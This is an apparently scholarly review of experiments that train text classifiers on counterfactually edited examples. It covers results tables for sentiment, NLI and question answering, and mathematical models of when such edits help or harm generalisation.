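Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. The Amazon reviews covered beauty, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy after training on 3,400 film reviews, half of them edited, and then after training on 3,400 unedited ones.

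| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 77.1 / 74.7 | 66.5 / 61.2 | 87.6 / 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.6 / 66.9 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 89.6 / 77.5 |
| Recurrent network | 82.7 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 86.2 / 78.0 |
| Recurrent network with ELMo | 78.4 / 79.1 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 |
| BERT | 85.1 / 80.0 | 82.9 / 79.3 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

Training on the edited examples improved out-of-distribution accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was the network that used ELMo, an earlier set of pre-trained word representations, on Amazon reviews. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp. The recurrent network and naive Bayes gained more than 12 points on average, but their controls had low accuracy. The recurrent network trained on ordinary reviews classified only 55.3% of the Twitter posts correctly, so it had the most room to improve.

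This is good evidence because the control is the right size and the test texts are natural. Its main weakness is that the paper reports a single score for each cell, with no measure of how much the score would vary between training runs or samples of reviews. Fourteen gains out of 15 are unlikely to be luck, but the comparisons are not independent, since all the classifiers learned from the same reviews and were evaluated on the same three test sets.

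Howard and colleagues checked this with 30 training runs for each condition. They split the film reviews into sentences and trained RoBERTa-base on 8,173 of them. In the control, all the sentences were unedited. In the other conditions, 2,203 were edits written either by the crowd workers or by a program. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the control.

| Source of the 2,203 edits | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | IMDb contrast set |
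|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | +1.5 | +2.4 | −0.2 | +6.0 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, neutral opening | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +3.1 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, first word only | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Antonyms | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| Deletion or replacement | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.2 |

The human edits still improve accuracy on Amazon and Twitter. The 95% intervals for the gain, based on the spread across the 30 runs, are about 1.0 to 2.0 points for Amazon and 1.5 to 3.2 for Twitter. Yelp shows no clear gain, perhaps because the control already scored 94.7%. The average gain over the three sources is 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 for BERT in the original experiment. The two experiments differ in the model, the amount of training data, the share of edits and the length of the texts, so we can't say which of these made the gain smaller.

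Training on edits made by antonym substitution raised accuracy on the contrast set by 2.6 points but barely changed accuracy on natural text from other sources. Testing only on edited reviews would have made the method appear to improve robustness in general.

Fewer than half of the generated NeuroCounterfactuals in the hand-checked sample described earlier had the intended label, yet training on them matched training on the human edits on Amazon. It also beat the control by 1.7 to 1.8 points on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The SST-2 gain is less trustworthy than the others because the language models that wrote the NeuroCounterfactuals had been fine-tuned on all of SST-2, including its test sentences, so some of their vocabulary may have reached the classifier. Howard and colleagues think it unlikely that the classifier was exposed to SST-2 directly.

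Edits still seem to help when ordinary data are plentiful. Dixit and colleagues added the 1,700 human edits to the full IMDb training set of 25,000 reviews and fine-tuned DeBERTa-base, a successor to BERT. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on a Twitter dataset called Senti140, by 3.6 on SST-2 and by 1.3 on Yelp. They report that results varied by less than 0.5 points between runs, so the Twitter gain is doubtful and the other two are fairly solid. The unaugmented model is nearly a size-matched control, because the edits enlarged the training set by only 7%. Edits therefore seem to provide something that thousands more film reviews do not, although in most of these comparisons they add a few points at best.

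### Natural language inference

Huang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on the NLI edits and found no advantage from the edits. They trained RoBERTa-base separately on the 1,700 seeds, on the seeds and edits combined (8,300 pairs), and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They then tested all three models on MultiNLI, whose texts are far more varied than SNLI's photo captions.

Adding edited pairs to the seeds raised the median score, but no more than adding ordinary SNLI pairs did. Without this control, the improvement in generalisation would have seemed to come from the edits rather than from the extra data.

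The augmented set also had less varied language than the ordinary pairs. The seeds contain 21,500 different four-word sequences, the seeds and edits together 42,500, and the ordinary pairs 60,200. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with this count between the seeds and the augmented set, so the team suggested that the gain came from more varied language. But the count can't fully explain accuracy, since the ordinary pairs had 42% more four-word sequences than the augmented set and did no better.

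On most of the diagnostic tests, which probe particular skills such as antonyms, arithmetic and logic, training on the edits again worked about as well as training on ordinary pairs. The exception was the negation test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's validation set. The phrase is a tautology, so the test is a large set of edits that preserve the correct label. The model trained with edits did worse on it than both the control and the model trained on the seeds alone, so adding the edits reduced accuracy on this test. The team speculates that the editors' habits strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that the seeds already contained.

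Results from Wen and colleagues are consistent with this. They added the human edits to 20,000 SNLI pairs and tested on the two halves of MultiNLI's evaluation data, one with the same kinds of text as MultiNLI's training set and one with different kinds. BERT-base gained 3.2 and 2.3 points on the two halves. RoBERTa-base, a stronger model, gained 0.8 points on one half and lost 0.1 on the other. They didn't include a size-matched control, so BERT's gains may come from having more training examples.

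The negative result comes from one collection of edits, one model and one natural test set, with seeds from a dataset whose captions are all similar. It rules out a large advantage for these edits at this size, but another set of NLI edits might still help.

### Question answering

Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on yes/no questions from BoolQ and tested it on the ordinary BoolQ test set, the 339 edited questions in the BoolQ contrast set, and 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a dataset with passages from other domains. Only the MultiRC questions are both natural and out of distribution.

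The first experiment used 3,700 questions in total and varied how many came from each cluster, from one question in each of 3,700 clusters to as many as four in each of 951 clusters. Cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets. The team interpreted this to mean that an edited question is as informative as an independent one, which is a weaker claim than saying it is more informative.

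They then held the number of clusters at 1,000 and added edits to them. Accuracy rose steadily as the training set grew from 1,000 to as many as 4,000 questions. Like the comparison with seeds in NLI, this shows that edits are useful extra data, but it doesn't show whether they are more useful than other extra data.

The third experiment fixed the budget instead of the number of questions. The team compared training on 1,500 independent questions with training on clusters of up to four questions that cost the same in total. When an edit cost 60% as much as a new question, the model trained on clusters was 9% more accurate on the contrast set and 4.5% more accurate on MultiRC, according to the paper's summary. However, a caption in the same paper gives the gains as 3% to 5%. The team estimated that an edit costs a third as much as a new question, and at that price the gains were about 10%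 and 5%.

These gains come from a larger training set, which the same budget allows only if edits cost less than new examples. Bowman's timings, described earlier, suggest that an edit may take as long to write as a new example. If so, the same budget would produce training sets of equal size, and most of the advantage would disappear, as it does in the size-matched comparison.

The MultiRC figure is also less certain because the test set has only 260 questions. At that size, an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The team averaged over five training samples, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from the small test set. The workers also wrote their edits to make a RoBERTa model unsure, so part of the gain may come from harder questions rather than from pairing each question with its edit.

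### Sexism and hate speech

Classifiers that flag abusive posts are often used on platforms other than the one they were trained on. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers trained with and without edited examples on sentiment, sexism and hate speech. Those trained with edited examples were less accurate on data from the original source but more accurate on data from other sources. On sentiment, BERT likewise lost 1.7 points on ordinary IMDb reviews but gained on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp.

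Higher accuracy can hide a new kind of error. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), members of the same team tested sexism and hate-speech classifiers on harmless posts that mention women or minority groups. The relevant measure is

false-positive rate = harmless posts that the classifier flags / all harmless posts.

Classifiers trained with edited examples had a higher false-positive rate on these posts than classifiers trained on unedited data. The problem was worst when the edits changed only the words that make a post sexist or hateful, and using several kinds of edit reduced it. Editors who made sexist posts harmless by deleting the gender words may have contributed to the higher false-positive rate.

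Such a change would barely affect overall accuracy. If 5% of the posts in a test set are harmless mentions of a group, and the false-positive rate on them rises from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by one point, which a small improvement elsewhere would cancel. Yet people who write about their own identity would have their posts flagged three times as often. Researchers who test models for this task on another source should therefore report false positives for each group along with accuracy.

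### Edits written by programs

The choice of control varies more for generated edits than for human edits. NeuroCounterfactuals had a proper size-matched control, which most of the other systems lacked.

Dixit and colleagues tested CORE, which rewrites a text using words from retrieved sentences, by adding 1,700 of its edits to the full IMDb training set. Their control added the same number of examples, but from Amazon film reviews instead of IMDb.

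| DeBERTa-base trained on | Senti140 | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb alone | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| IMDb and Amazon film reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| IMDb and human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| IMDb and CORE edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

The CORE edits raise SST-2 accuracy by 17.7 points over this control but by 6.2 over the unaugmented model, because adding Amazon reviews cut accuracy by more than 11 points. Mixing 1,700 genuine film reviews into 25,000 others is unlikely to cause such a large drop by itself. A more likely cause is a mismatch in how the two datasets label or format reviews, so the unaugmented model is the better baseline here.

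CORE's gains of 2.8, 6.2 and 2.0 points are larger than those from human edits, even though the team found that 41% of the CORE reviews it checked by hand were faulty. The team credits the variety of the edits. Exposure to Yelp's vocabulary may also have contributed. CORE inserts words from retrieved sentences into its edits, and some of those sentences come from Yelp reviews, so the classifier may have seen some of Yelp's vocabulary before it was tested on Yelp. On the contrast set, human edits do better than CORE, which fits the suspicion that human editors share habits that a model can learn.

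In NLI, the team added 9,500 CORE edits to MultiNLI and compared them with about as many examples from WaNLI, a dataset built from MultiNLI with human supervision. Overall, the two kinds of data worked about equally well. Training on the CORE edits gave accuracy 0.5 points lower on SNLI, 2.2 points higher on WaNLI's test set, and 1.7 points higher on HANS, where each hypothesis reuses the premise's words. On a set of adversarially written pairs, accuracy was lower with the CORE edits in two of three rounds. CORE's retrieval collection also included SNLI and WaNLI, so neither test set was entirely new to it.

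On HANS, training on edits that GPT-3 wrote without retrieved words lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 64.4%, while training on CORE's edits, which GPT-3 wrote with retrieved words, raised it to 72.6%.

Wen and colleagues compared AutoCAD with three ways of making label-preserving copies: replacing words with synonyms, translating the text into another language and back, and having BERT fill in blanked words. This controls for the number of examples, but a paraphrase of an original example contains less new information than a new example. For NLI, they started from 20,000 SNLI pairs. AutoCAD improved accuracy on MultiNLI for all four models they tested and beat all three kinds of copy with each one.

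| Model | MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | MultiNLI, other kinds of text | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +6.7 | +6.4 | +2.4 |
| BERT-large | +5.2 | +4.9 | +1.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | +2.1 | +1.6 | +0.2 |

The gains are measured against training on the 20,000 seeds alone. The two BERT models also improved on SNLI itself, where the test data came from the same source as the seeds, so part of their gain probably comes from having more data. The RoBERTa models hardly improved on SNLI and gained much less on MultiNLI. A control trained on an equal number of unedited examples would have been easy to add, since SNLI has more than 500,000 other labelled pairs.

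For sentiment, AutoCAD started from about 8,500 sentences in SST-2, and the test sets were IMDb and Yelp. It improved on the seed sentences alone by 0.8 to 4.1 points in all eight comparisons, but at least one of the three copying methods beat it in four of them. On the edited reviews from the CAD dataset and the contrast sets, AutoCAD beat all three copying methods in seven of eight comparisons. Changing the label has a clear advantage when the test consists of label-changing edits, but that advantage is hard to find on natural reviews.

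*DISCO* reports improvements in NLI over models trained without augmentation, which is again a comparison with less data.

CoBA, from Jin and colleagues, is the most recent of these systems and has the least informative comparison. They trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2 and Yelp, but reported AUROC instead of accuracy. CoBA raised AUROC from 63.2 without augmentation to 83.2 on SST-2, and from 61.2 to 74.0 on Yelp. Paraphrases written by a language model, with the labels unchanged, reached 83.0 and 71.6, so their gain on SST-2 was almost as large as CoBA's.

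These figures may not measure classification. An AUROC of 63.2 would be very poor for a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews and tested on sentences about films, given that DeBERTa-base got 84.6% right in the same situation. The paper compares its figures with those of ReAct, a method for detecting inputs from outside the training distribution, and takes the ReAct figures from a benchmark for such detection. If CoBA's figures also measure detection, they aren't evidence about accuracy.

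Another baseline in the paper looks wrong. BERT-base without augmentation scores 52.3% on the edited IMDb reviews, little better than guessing, and CoBA raises this to 87.2%. But in the 2019 experiments, BERT scored 82.2% on edited reviews after training on 1,700 unedited ones. CoBA's gain on edited SNLI pairs, from 70.2% to 75.8%, is more plausible.

### The results side by side

The table gives gains in percentage points over the stated comparison. "Natural" means text from another source that nobody edited for the test.

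| Task and edits | Model | Training examples | Compared with | Gain on natural data | Gain on edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, human (Kaushik and colleagues) | BERT | 3,400 | Size-matched control | Amazon +5.1, Twitter +3.6, Yelp +4.1 | IMDb edits +9.0 |
| Sentiment, human (Howard and colleagues) | RoBERTa-base | 8,173 sentences | Size-matched control | Amazon +1.5, Twitter +2.4, Yelp −0.2 | Contrast set +6.0 |
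| Sentiment, NeuroCounterfactuals with neutral opening | RoBERTa-base | 8,173 sentences | Size-matched control | Amazon +1.5, Twitter +0.8, Yelp +0.1 | Contrast set +3.1 |
| Sentiment, human (Dixit and colleagues) | DeBERTa-base | 26,700 | Original 25,000 | Senti140 +0.5, SST-2 +3.6, Yelp +1.3 | Contrast set +5.3 |
| Sentiment, CORE | DeBERTa-base | 26,700 | Original 25,000 | Senti140 +2.8, SST-2 +6.2, Yelp +2.0 | Contrast set +3.3 |
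| Sentiment, AutoCAD | RoBERTa-large | 8,500 and edits | Seeds alone | IMDb +4.1, Yelp +0.8 | Contrast set +5.3 |
| NLI, human (Huang and colleagues) | RoBERTa-base | 8,300 | Size-matched control | MultiNLI: none | Not tested |
| NLI, human (Kaushik and colleagues) | BERT | 8,300 | Size-matched control | Not tested | SNLI edits +11.7 |
| NLI, CORE | DeBERTa-base | MultiNLI and 9,500 edits | Similar number from WaNLI | SNLI −0.5, WaNLI +2.2 | Not tested |
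| NLI, AutoCAD | RoBERTa-large | 20,000 and edits | Seeds alone | MultiNLI +2.1 and +1.6 | SNLI edits +2.7 |
| NLI, CoBA | BERT-base | SNLI and edits | SNLI alone | Not tested | SNLI edits +5.6 |
| Yes/no questions, human (Khashabi and colleagues) | RoBERTa-large | 3,700 | Size-matched control | No effect on two of the three test sets | Included in the three |
| Yes/no questions, human, at 60% of the price | RoBERTa-large | About 2,100 | 1,500 new questions | MultiRC about +4.5 | Contrast set about +9 |

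Training on edited examples helps most on other edited texts. In every row that reports separate gains for both kinds of test, except CORE on sentiment, the gain on edited data is larger than any gain on natural data. Compared with a size-matched control, accuracy on edited text rises by 3 to 12 points even where accuracy on natural text doesn't rise. Tests on contrast sets or held-out edits alone therefore can't support a claim about new domains.

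On natural text, edited examples improve accuracy more than ordinary examples only in sentiment analysis. This advantage appears with three models and persists with a training set of 25,000 reviews, so it is probably real, but for human edits it ranges from nothing to about 5 points. In NLI and question answering, human edits helped about as much as ordinary examples. Each of these two findings rests on a single collection of edits, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the tasks or from how people edited the examples.

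None of the experiments with positive NLI results had a size-matched control of ordinary pairs from the same source. Editing may explain part of AutoCAD's gain of more than 6 points with BERT-base, since paraphrases of the same seeds helped little. But human edits also seemed to help in NLI until they were compared with additional SNLI examples.

There is little evidence for current models. The largest classifier in the table is RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million parameters. The 2025 paper on CoBA adds ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, but tests it only on the datasets it was trained on. Its accuracy on IMDb rose from 94.1% to 96.9% with CoBA and to 95.1% with paraphrases. The paper also includes a small hate-speech experiment with a newer DeBERTa, again on a single dataset, where accuracy was 91.1% without augmentation, 92.2% with paraphrases and 92.6% with CoBA. A limited search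 found no size-matched test of counterfactual edits on an instruction-tuned language model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers designing such a test would also have to decide what counts as another source, because the training data of a model trained on much of the web probably already includes film reviews, product reviews and tweets.

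## Why edited examples help in some cases and hurt in others

Training on human-edited examples works better than training on an equal number of ordinary examples in sentiment analysis, but not in NLI. Three papers offer mathematical analyses relevant to this difference. Kaushik and colleagues, in their 2020 follow-up, explain why edits should help. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how the same edits can hurt. Veitch and colleagues derive what must be true of a model that ignores a spurious feature.

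### Noise on causal and spurious features

In the simplest version of the 2020 model, a text has two numerical features. The causal one, *x₁*, might be how favourable the opinion words are, and the spurious one, *x₂*, how romantic the film is. A hidden variable *z*, such as the kind of studio behind the film, influences both, but only *x₁* influences the label *y*:

*x₁* = *bz* + *u₁*

*x₂* = *cz* + *u₂*

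*y* = *ax₁* + *u₃*,

where the *u* terms are independent random variation. A linear regression that predicts *y* from both features gives *x₁* the weight *a* and *x₂* the weight 0. The spurious feature correlates with the label, but it adds no information to a perfect measurement of *x₁*.

This changes when the measurement of *x₁* is noisy. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1, let *z* and the *u* terms have variance 1, and add noise of variance *s* to *x₁*. The weights become

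weight on *x₁* = 3 / (3 + 2*s*)

weight on *x₂* = *s* / (3 + 2*s*).

With *s* = 1, the causal weight is 0.6 and the spurious weight is 0.2. With *s* = 3, the two weights are equal. As *s* grows without limit, the causal weight approaches 0 and the spurious weight approaches 0.5. The regression uses the spurious feature to make up for lost information about the causal one, because both depend on *z*.

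Noise on *x₂* has the opposite effect, shifting weight from *x₂* to *x₁*, but only if *x₁* is noisy too. With *s* = 1, adding noise of variance 3 to *x₂* cuts its weight from 0.20 to 0.07 and raises the weight on *x₁* from 0.60 to 0.64. With *s* = 0, the same noise changes nothing because *x₂* already had no weight.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on a limited sample represents the causal features imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to noise, even though text is not literally noisy.

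The same analysis also covers the reverse direction, in which the reviewer's opinion shapes the words. The label causes *x₁*, while *x₂* is caused by another attribute, such as genre, that shares a hidden cause with the label. A regression then uses the spurious feature *x₂* even without measurement noise, because *x₁* is only an imprecise sign of the opinion behind it. With all coefficients and variances set to 1, the weights are 0.625 on *x₁* and 0.125 on *x₂*.

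A counterfactual edit gives each text a second version with a different *x₁*, the opposite label and the same *x₂*. In the combined data, *x₂* occurs equally with both labels and no longer correlates with *x₁*, so the weight on *x₂* is zero however noisy *x₁* is. This holds whether *x₁* causes the label or the label causes *x₁*.

### Replacing marked and unmarked words

The model can be tested by replacing words in the text with random ones. If the words that editors changed correspond to *x₁*, replacing them should make a classifier rely on spurious features and do especially badly on text from other sources. Replacing the other words should lower accuracy on the original source but do less harm on other sources, or even help.

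Kaushik and colleagues tried both on the original reviews from the CAD training set, replacing a growing share of either the edited words or the remaining words before training. The table gives accuracy after full replacement.

| Classifier and test set | No noise | Edited words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
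| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| SVM, edited IMDb reviews | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| BERT, edited IMDb reviews | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |

The SVM behaves as predicted. Without the edited words, it loses 11 points on IMDb and 28 on Yelp, and it falls to 17.1% on edited reviews because the remaining words still point to the old label. Without the other words, it loses 10 points on IMDb but gains a little on Amazon and Yelp.

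BERT's results match only half of the prediction. Replacing the edited words with random ones hurts it most on other sources, as predicted, but replacing the other words also lowers its accuracy by 14 points on both Amazon and Yelp. On Twitter, accuracy falls by 17.7 points, more than the 16.1 on IMDb. Editors changed only about a sixth of each review, so replacing the rest turns most of the text into random words, which may be too unlike the prose BERT was pre-trained on. Some of the replaced words may also have been causal.

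BERT's accuracy on Yelp rises slightly, from 83.7% to 85.4%, when noise replaces 10% of the unedited words. But it rises more when the words are chosen by a saliency method, which ranks words by their influence on a classifier. Accuracy reaches 88.3% when noise replaces 10% of the words ranked as influential, and 88.0% when it replaces 10% of the others. Either a little noise helps BERT regardless of which words it replaces, or the score without noise came from an unusually weak run. In both cases, the improvement is poor evidence that the unedited words are spurious.

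The team repeated the test on reviews in which annotators had only highlighted the reasons for the label. With Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts, replacing the highlighted words cut accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 62.2%. According to the paper's text, replacing the other words raised accuracy by 3.9 points, but its table shows a drop of 3.9 points, to 84.7%.

In NLI, the team used BERT to distinguish entailment from contradiction in SNLI pairs with at least ten highlighted words. Replacing the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on SNLI and by 22.3 and 25.4 on the two halves of MultiNLI. Replacing the other words lowered it by 6.2 points on SNLI and by 4.8 and 5.1 on MultiNLI, so accuracy fell slightly less out of distribution than on SNLI, but it did not rise. The size of the difference between the two kinds of replacement is also hard to interpret, because many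 of these pairs contain far more highlighted words than other words.

People's choices differed from a machine's. When the team replaced every word that an attention-based classifier focused on, the SVM lost only about 4 points on both IMDb and Yelp.

### Human edits against style transfer

Kaushik and colleagues also asked whether a program could have written the edits. They used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment while trying to keep its content. For each system, they trained four kinds of classifier on 1,700 original reviews and their rewritten versions.

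| BERT trained on 3,400 reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals and the best program's edits | 78.4 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| Originals only | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

Human edits beat all four programs with every classifier on every test set. The programs' output beat the same number of original reviews in only 8 of the 48 comparisons, though the paper describes it as often better.

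The programs edited poorly. They worked sentence by sentence and cut off long sentences, and a BERT model trained only on one program's rewritten reviews scored 37.9% on ordinary reviews, worse than guessing. The comparison therefore shows that bad edits don't help, but it doesn't show that good edits have to be written by a person. Two years later, models trained with CORE's machine-written edits did better on natural reviews than models trained with human edits.

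These test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, unlike those in the 2019 experiments. BERT's advantage over the size-matched control is 3.3 points on Amazon (5.1 in 2019), 10.2 on Twitter (3.6) and 2.3 on Yelp (4.1). The size of the sentiment gain evidently depends a good deal on how researchers assemble the test.

### Edits that change only some causal features

The 2020 model has a single causal feature, so an edit that changes the label must change that feature. Most texts have several causal features. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is an entailment. An editor can make it a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, "two" occurs equally often with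 both labels, so a classifier that counts words gives it no weight and fails on the pair with "three".

They formalise this by giving each text a label *y* of +1 or −1, a set of causal features with average *y*μᵣ and a set of spurious features with average *y*μₛ. The features vary independently around those averages. An edit vector *z* turns the example (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *z*, −*y*). The ideal edit moves the causal features by −2*y*μᵣ, from one class's average to the other's, and leaves the spurious features unchanged.

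If the training set contains every original and its ideal edit, the spurious features have no correlation with the label or with the causal features, so least-squares regression gives them zero weight. This produces the invariant model, which uses all the causal features and nothing else.

The causal features can be split into a part with average *y*μ₁, which editors change, and a part with average *y*μ₂, which they leave alone. Like a spurious feature, the unedited part keeps its old value when the label flips, so regression gives both zero weight.

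Whether partial edits are better than none depends on how much they cover. Let every feature have variance 1 around its average, let μᵣ and μₛ both have length 1, and let *a* = ‖μ₁‖² be the share of the causal signal that editors change. The regression weights are

without edits: μᵣ/3 on the causal features and μₛ/3 on the spurious ones

after partial edits: μ₁/(1 + *a*) on the edited features and 0 on the rest

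invariant model: μᵣ/2 on the causal features and 0 on the spurious ones.

Joshi and He define error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the invariant model's output, on test data where the spurious features no longer depend on the label. Without edits, the causal weights are too small by μᵣ/6, which contributes 1/18, and the spurious weights contribute 1/9, for a total of 1/6. After partial edits, the error is

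(1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)).

The same assumptions also determine accuracy, which is 76.0% without edits.

| Share of causal signal edited (*a*) | Error after edits | Error without edits | Accuracy after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 81.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 84.1% |

Edits therefore help when they cover more than half of the causal signal and hurt when they cover less. The paper puts the threshold at about 0.767 instead of 0.5 because of a mistake in its appendix. The derivation treats the edited and unedited causal features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. This drops a term and overstates the error with partial edits, giving 0.33 instead of 0.17 at *a* = 0.5.

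In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyse the same situation with a different classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, and measure how closely its weights align with the invariant model's. With the values used here, their formulas give a similarity of √*a* after partial edits and √½ without edits, which are again equal at *a* = 0.5.

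The threshold is not a constant of nature. If the spurious averages have squared length *m* instead of 1, the same calculation puts it at

*a* = 1 / (1 + *m*).

Edits have to cover 80% of the causal signal before they help when the spurious feature is weak (*m* = 0.25), but only 25% when it is strong (*m* = 3). So the same set of edits can help on a badly biased dataset and hurt on a cleaner one.

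In this set-up, the effect of edits also depends on their share of the training set. If edits make up a share *p* of the examples, a feature that nobody edits keeps 1 − 2*p* of its association with the label, which is none when half the examples are edits and 80% when a tenth are. A small share of edits therefore helps little against spurious features, but also does little harm to causal features that editors neglect. Editors may also change a feature in only some of the texts they edit. If half the examples are edits and editors change a feature in a share *e* of them, the feature keeps a share *e* of its association. Two editors of the same review often choose different passages, so most opinion words probably lose some but not all of their weight.

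### Testing one kind of edit on another

Joshi and He looked for this effect by sorting existing edits into perturbation types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI seed examples and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on each type. They compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Scores are averages over five training runs.

| Trained on | Words replaced | Insertions | Phrases replaced | Quantifiers | Negations | Deletions |
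|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions scores 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on negations, where a model with ordinary training scores 69.3%. On edit types missing from the training data, training on edits did worse than training on ordinary pairs in 11 of 15 comparisons. Training on replaced phrases transferred best to other types, probably because that category is broad enough to include changes much like them.

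The 14-point gap on the negation test is the most striking result but also the least certain. The test has only 80 texts, so the gap is barely distinguishable from chance, and repeated training runs don't reduce that uncertainty. When the team repeated the experiment with different samples of SNLI, the gap shrank to 9 points. The 7-point loss on replaced words is more reliable because that test has 406 texts.

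The harm disappeared when edited examples were a small part of the training data. With 7,000 examples, a tenth of them insertions, the model scored 77.3% on negations, the same as with ordinary pairs alone. The gain on insertions also fell, from 4.4 points to 0.9. The linear model predicts both changes because unedited features keep most of their association with the label when so few examples are edited.

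The BoolQ results fit the theory less well. Joshi and He replaced up to 7% of 9,427 ordinary questions with edited ones, all with the same type of edit. This raised accuracy on other types of edit in 10 of 12 comparisons, sometimes by about 10 points. For example, training on questions with replaced words raised accuracy on quantifier edits from 61.0% to 70.8%. The theory explains why so few edits did little harm, but not why they helped so much with other types. Perhaps training on any type of edit makes a question-answering model more sensitive to the question's wording, or adapts it to the editors' style.

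### Variety, quantity and new artefacts

If missing perturbation types are the problem, adding types should help even when the number of examples stays fixed. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples, began with insertions alone and added one type at a time. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with the number of types, and with all of them it was higher than after ordinary SNLI training. This is the most direct support for their explanation, but they report only one order of adding types, and since insertions had transferred poorly, almost any addition could have helped.

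Adding more edits of the same mixture did not have this effect. On MultiNLI, augmented data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy with augmented data levelled off, while accuracy with ordinary data kept improving. When models trained with BoolQ edits were tested on MultiRC, the two kinds of data did about equally well at 1,000 examples, and adding more edits lowered the score. Joshi and He infer that new ordinary examples keep introducing new causal features, while new edits mostly repeat the same kinds of change.

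A better pre-trained model also reduced the benefit. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, a difference within the noise. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. A model that already learns many causal features from ordinary examples gains less from edits, and it loses more if they lead it to neglect the features that were not edited. Huang and colleagues also used RoBERTa in their size-matched NLI comparison, which found no advantage for edits.

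Edits can also do harm by adding artefacts. The edit vector has a component for spurious features, which an ideal editor leaves at zero. An editor who writes "not" into every contradiction changes a spurious feature along with the label. In the linear model, if this change equals the distance between the two class averages, the spurious association in the combined data is as strong as before editing. A larger change makes the association stronger.

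Joshi and He found that two associations were stronger in the NLI edits than in the seeds. Hypotheses with a negation word were more often contradictions, and hypotheses that shared over 90% of their words with the premise were more often entailments. The first association affected the models. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on as many ordinary pairs. On the test that appends "and false is not true" to hypotheses, the accuracies were 49.6% and 57.5%, respectively.

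The evidence that the second one changed a model's behaviour is weaker. Both models scored below 10% on HANS examples where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. These scores are too low to tell whether the edits made matters worse.

### Counterfactual invariance

A predictor is counterfactually invariant to a property *z* if changing *z* and nothing else, which is a label-preserving edit, never changes its output. Veitch and colleagues wanted to train such predictors without writing any edits, using only ordinary texts with a record of *z*, such as each film's genre.

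They divide a text into three parts: one that *z* doesn't influence, one that *z* influences but that doesn't affect the label, and one that *z* influences and that does affect the label. An invariant predictor can use only the first part. The pattern that its outputs must follow in ordinary data depends on the causal direction, and two examples show why.

In film reviews, the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of romance and horror reviews, and 70% of the romance reviews and 30% of the horror reviews are positive. A perfect sentiment classifier would label those same shares positive, so its outputs would correlate with genre. Among reviews with the same rating, however, its outputs would not vary by genre, so the right constraint is independence from genre within each rating. Forcing the classifier to label equal shares of both genres positive would make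 it misclassify at least 20% of the reviews.

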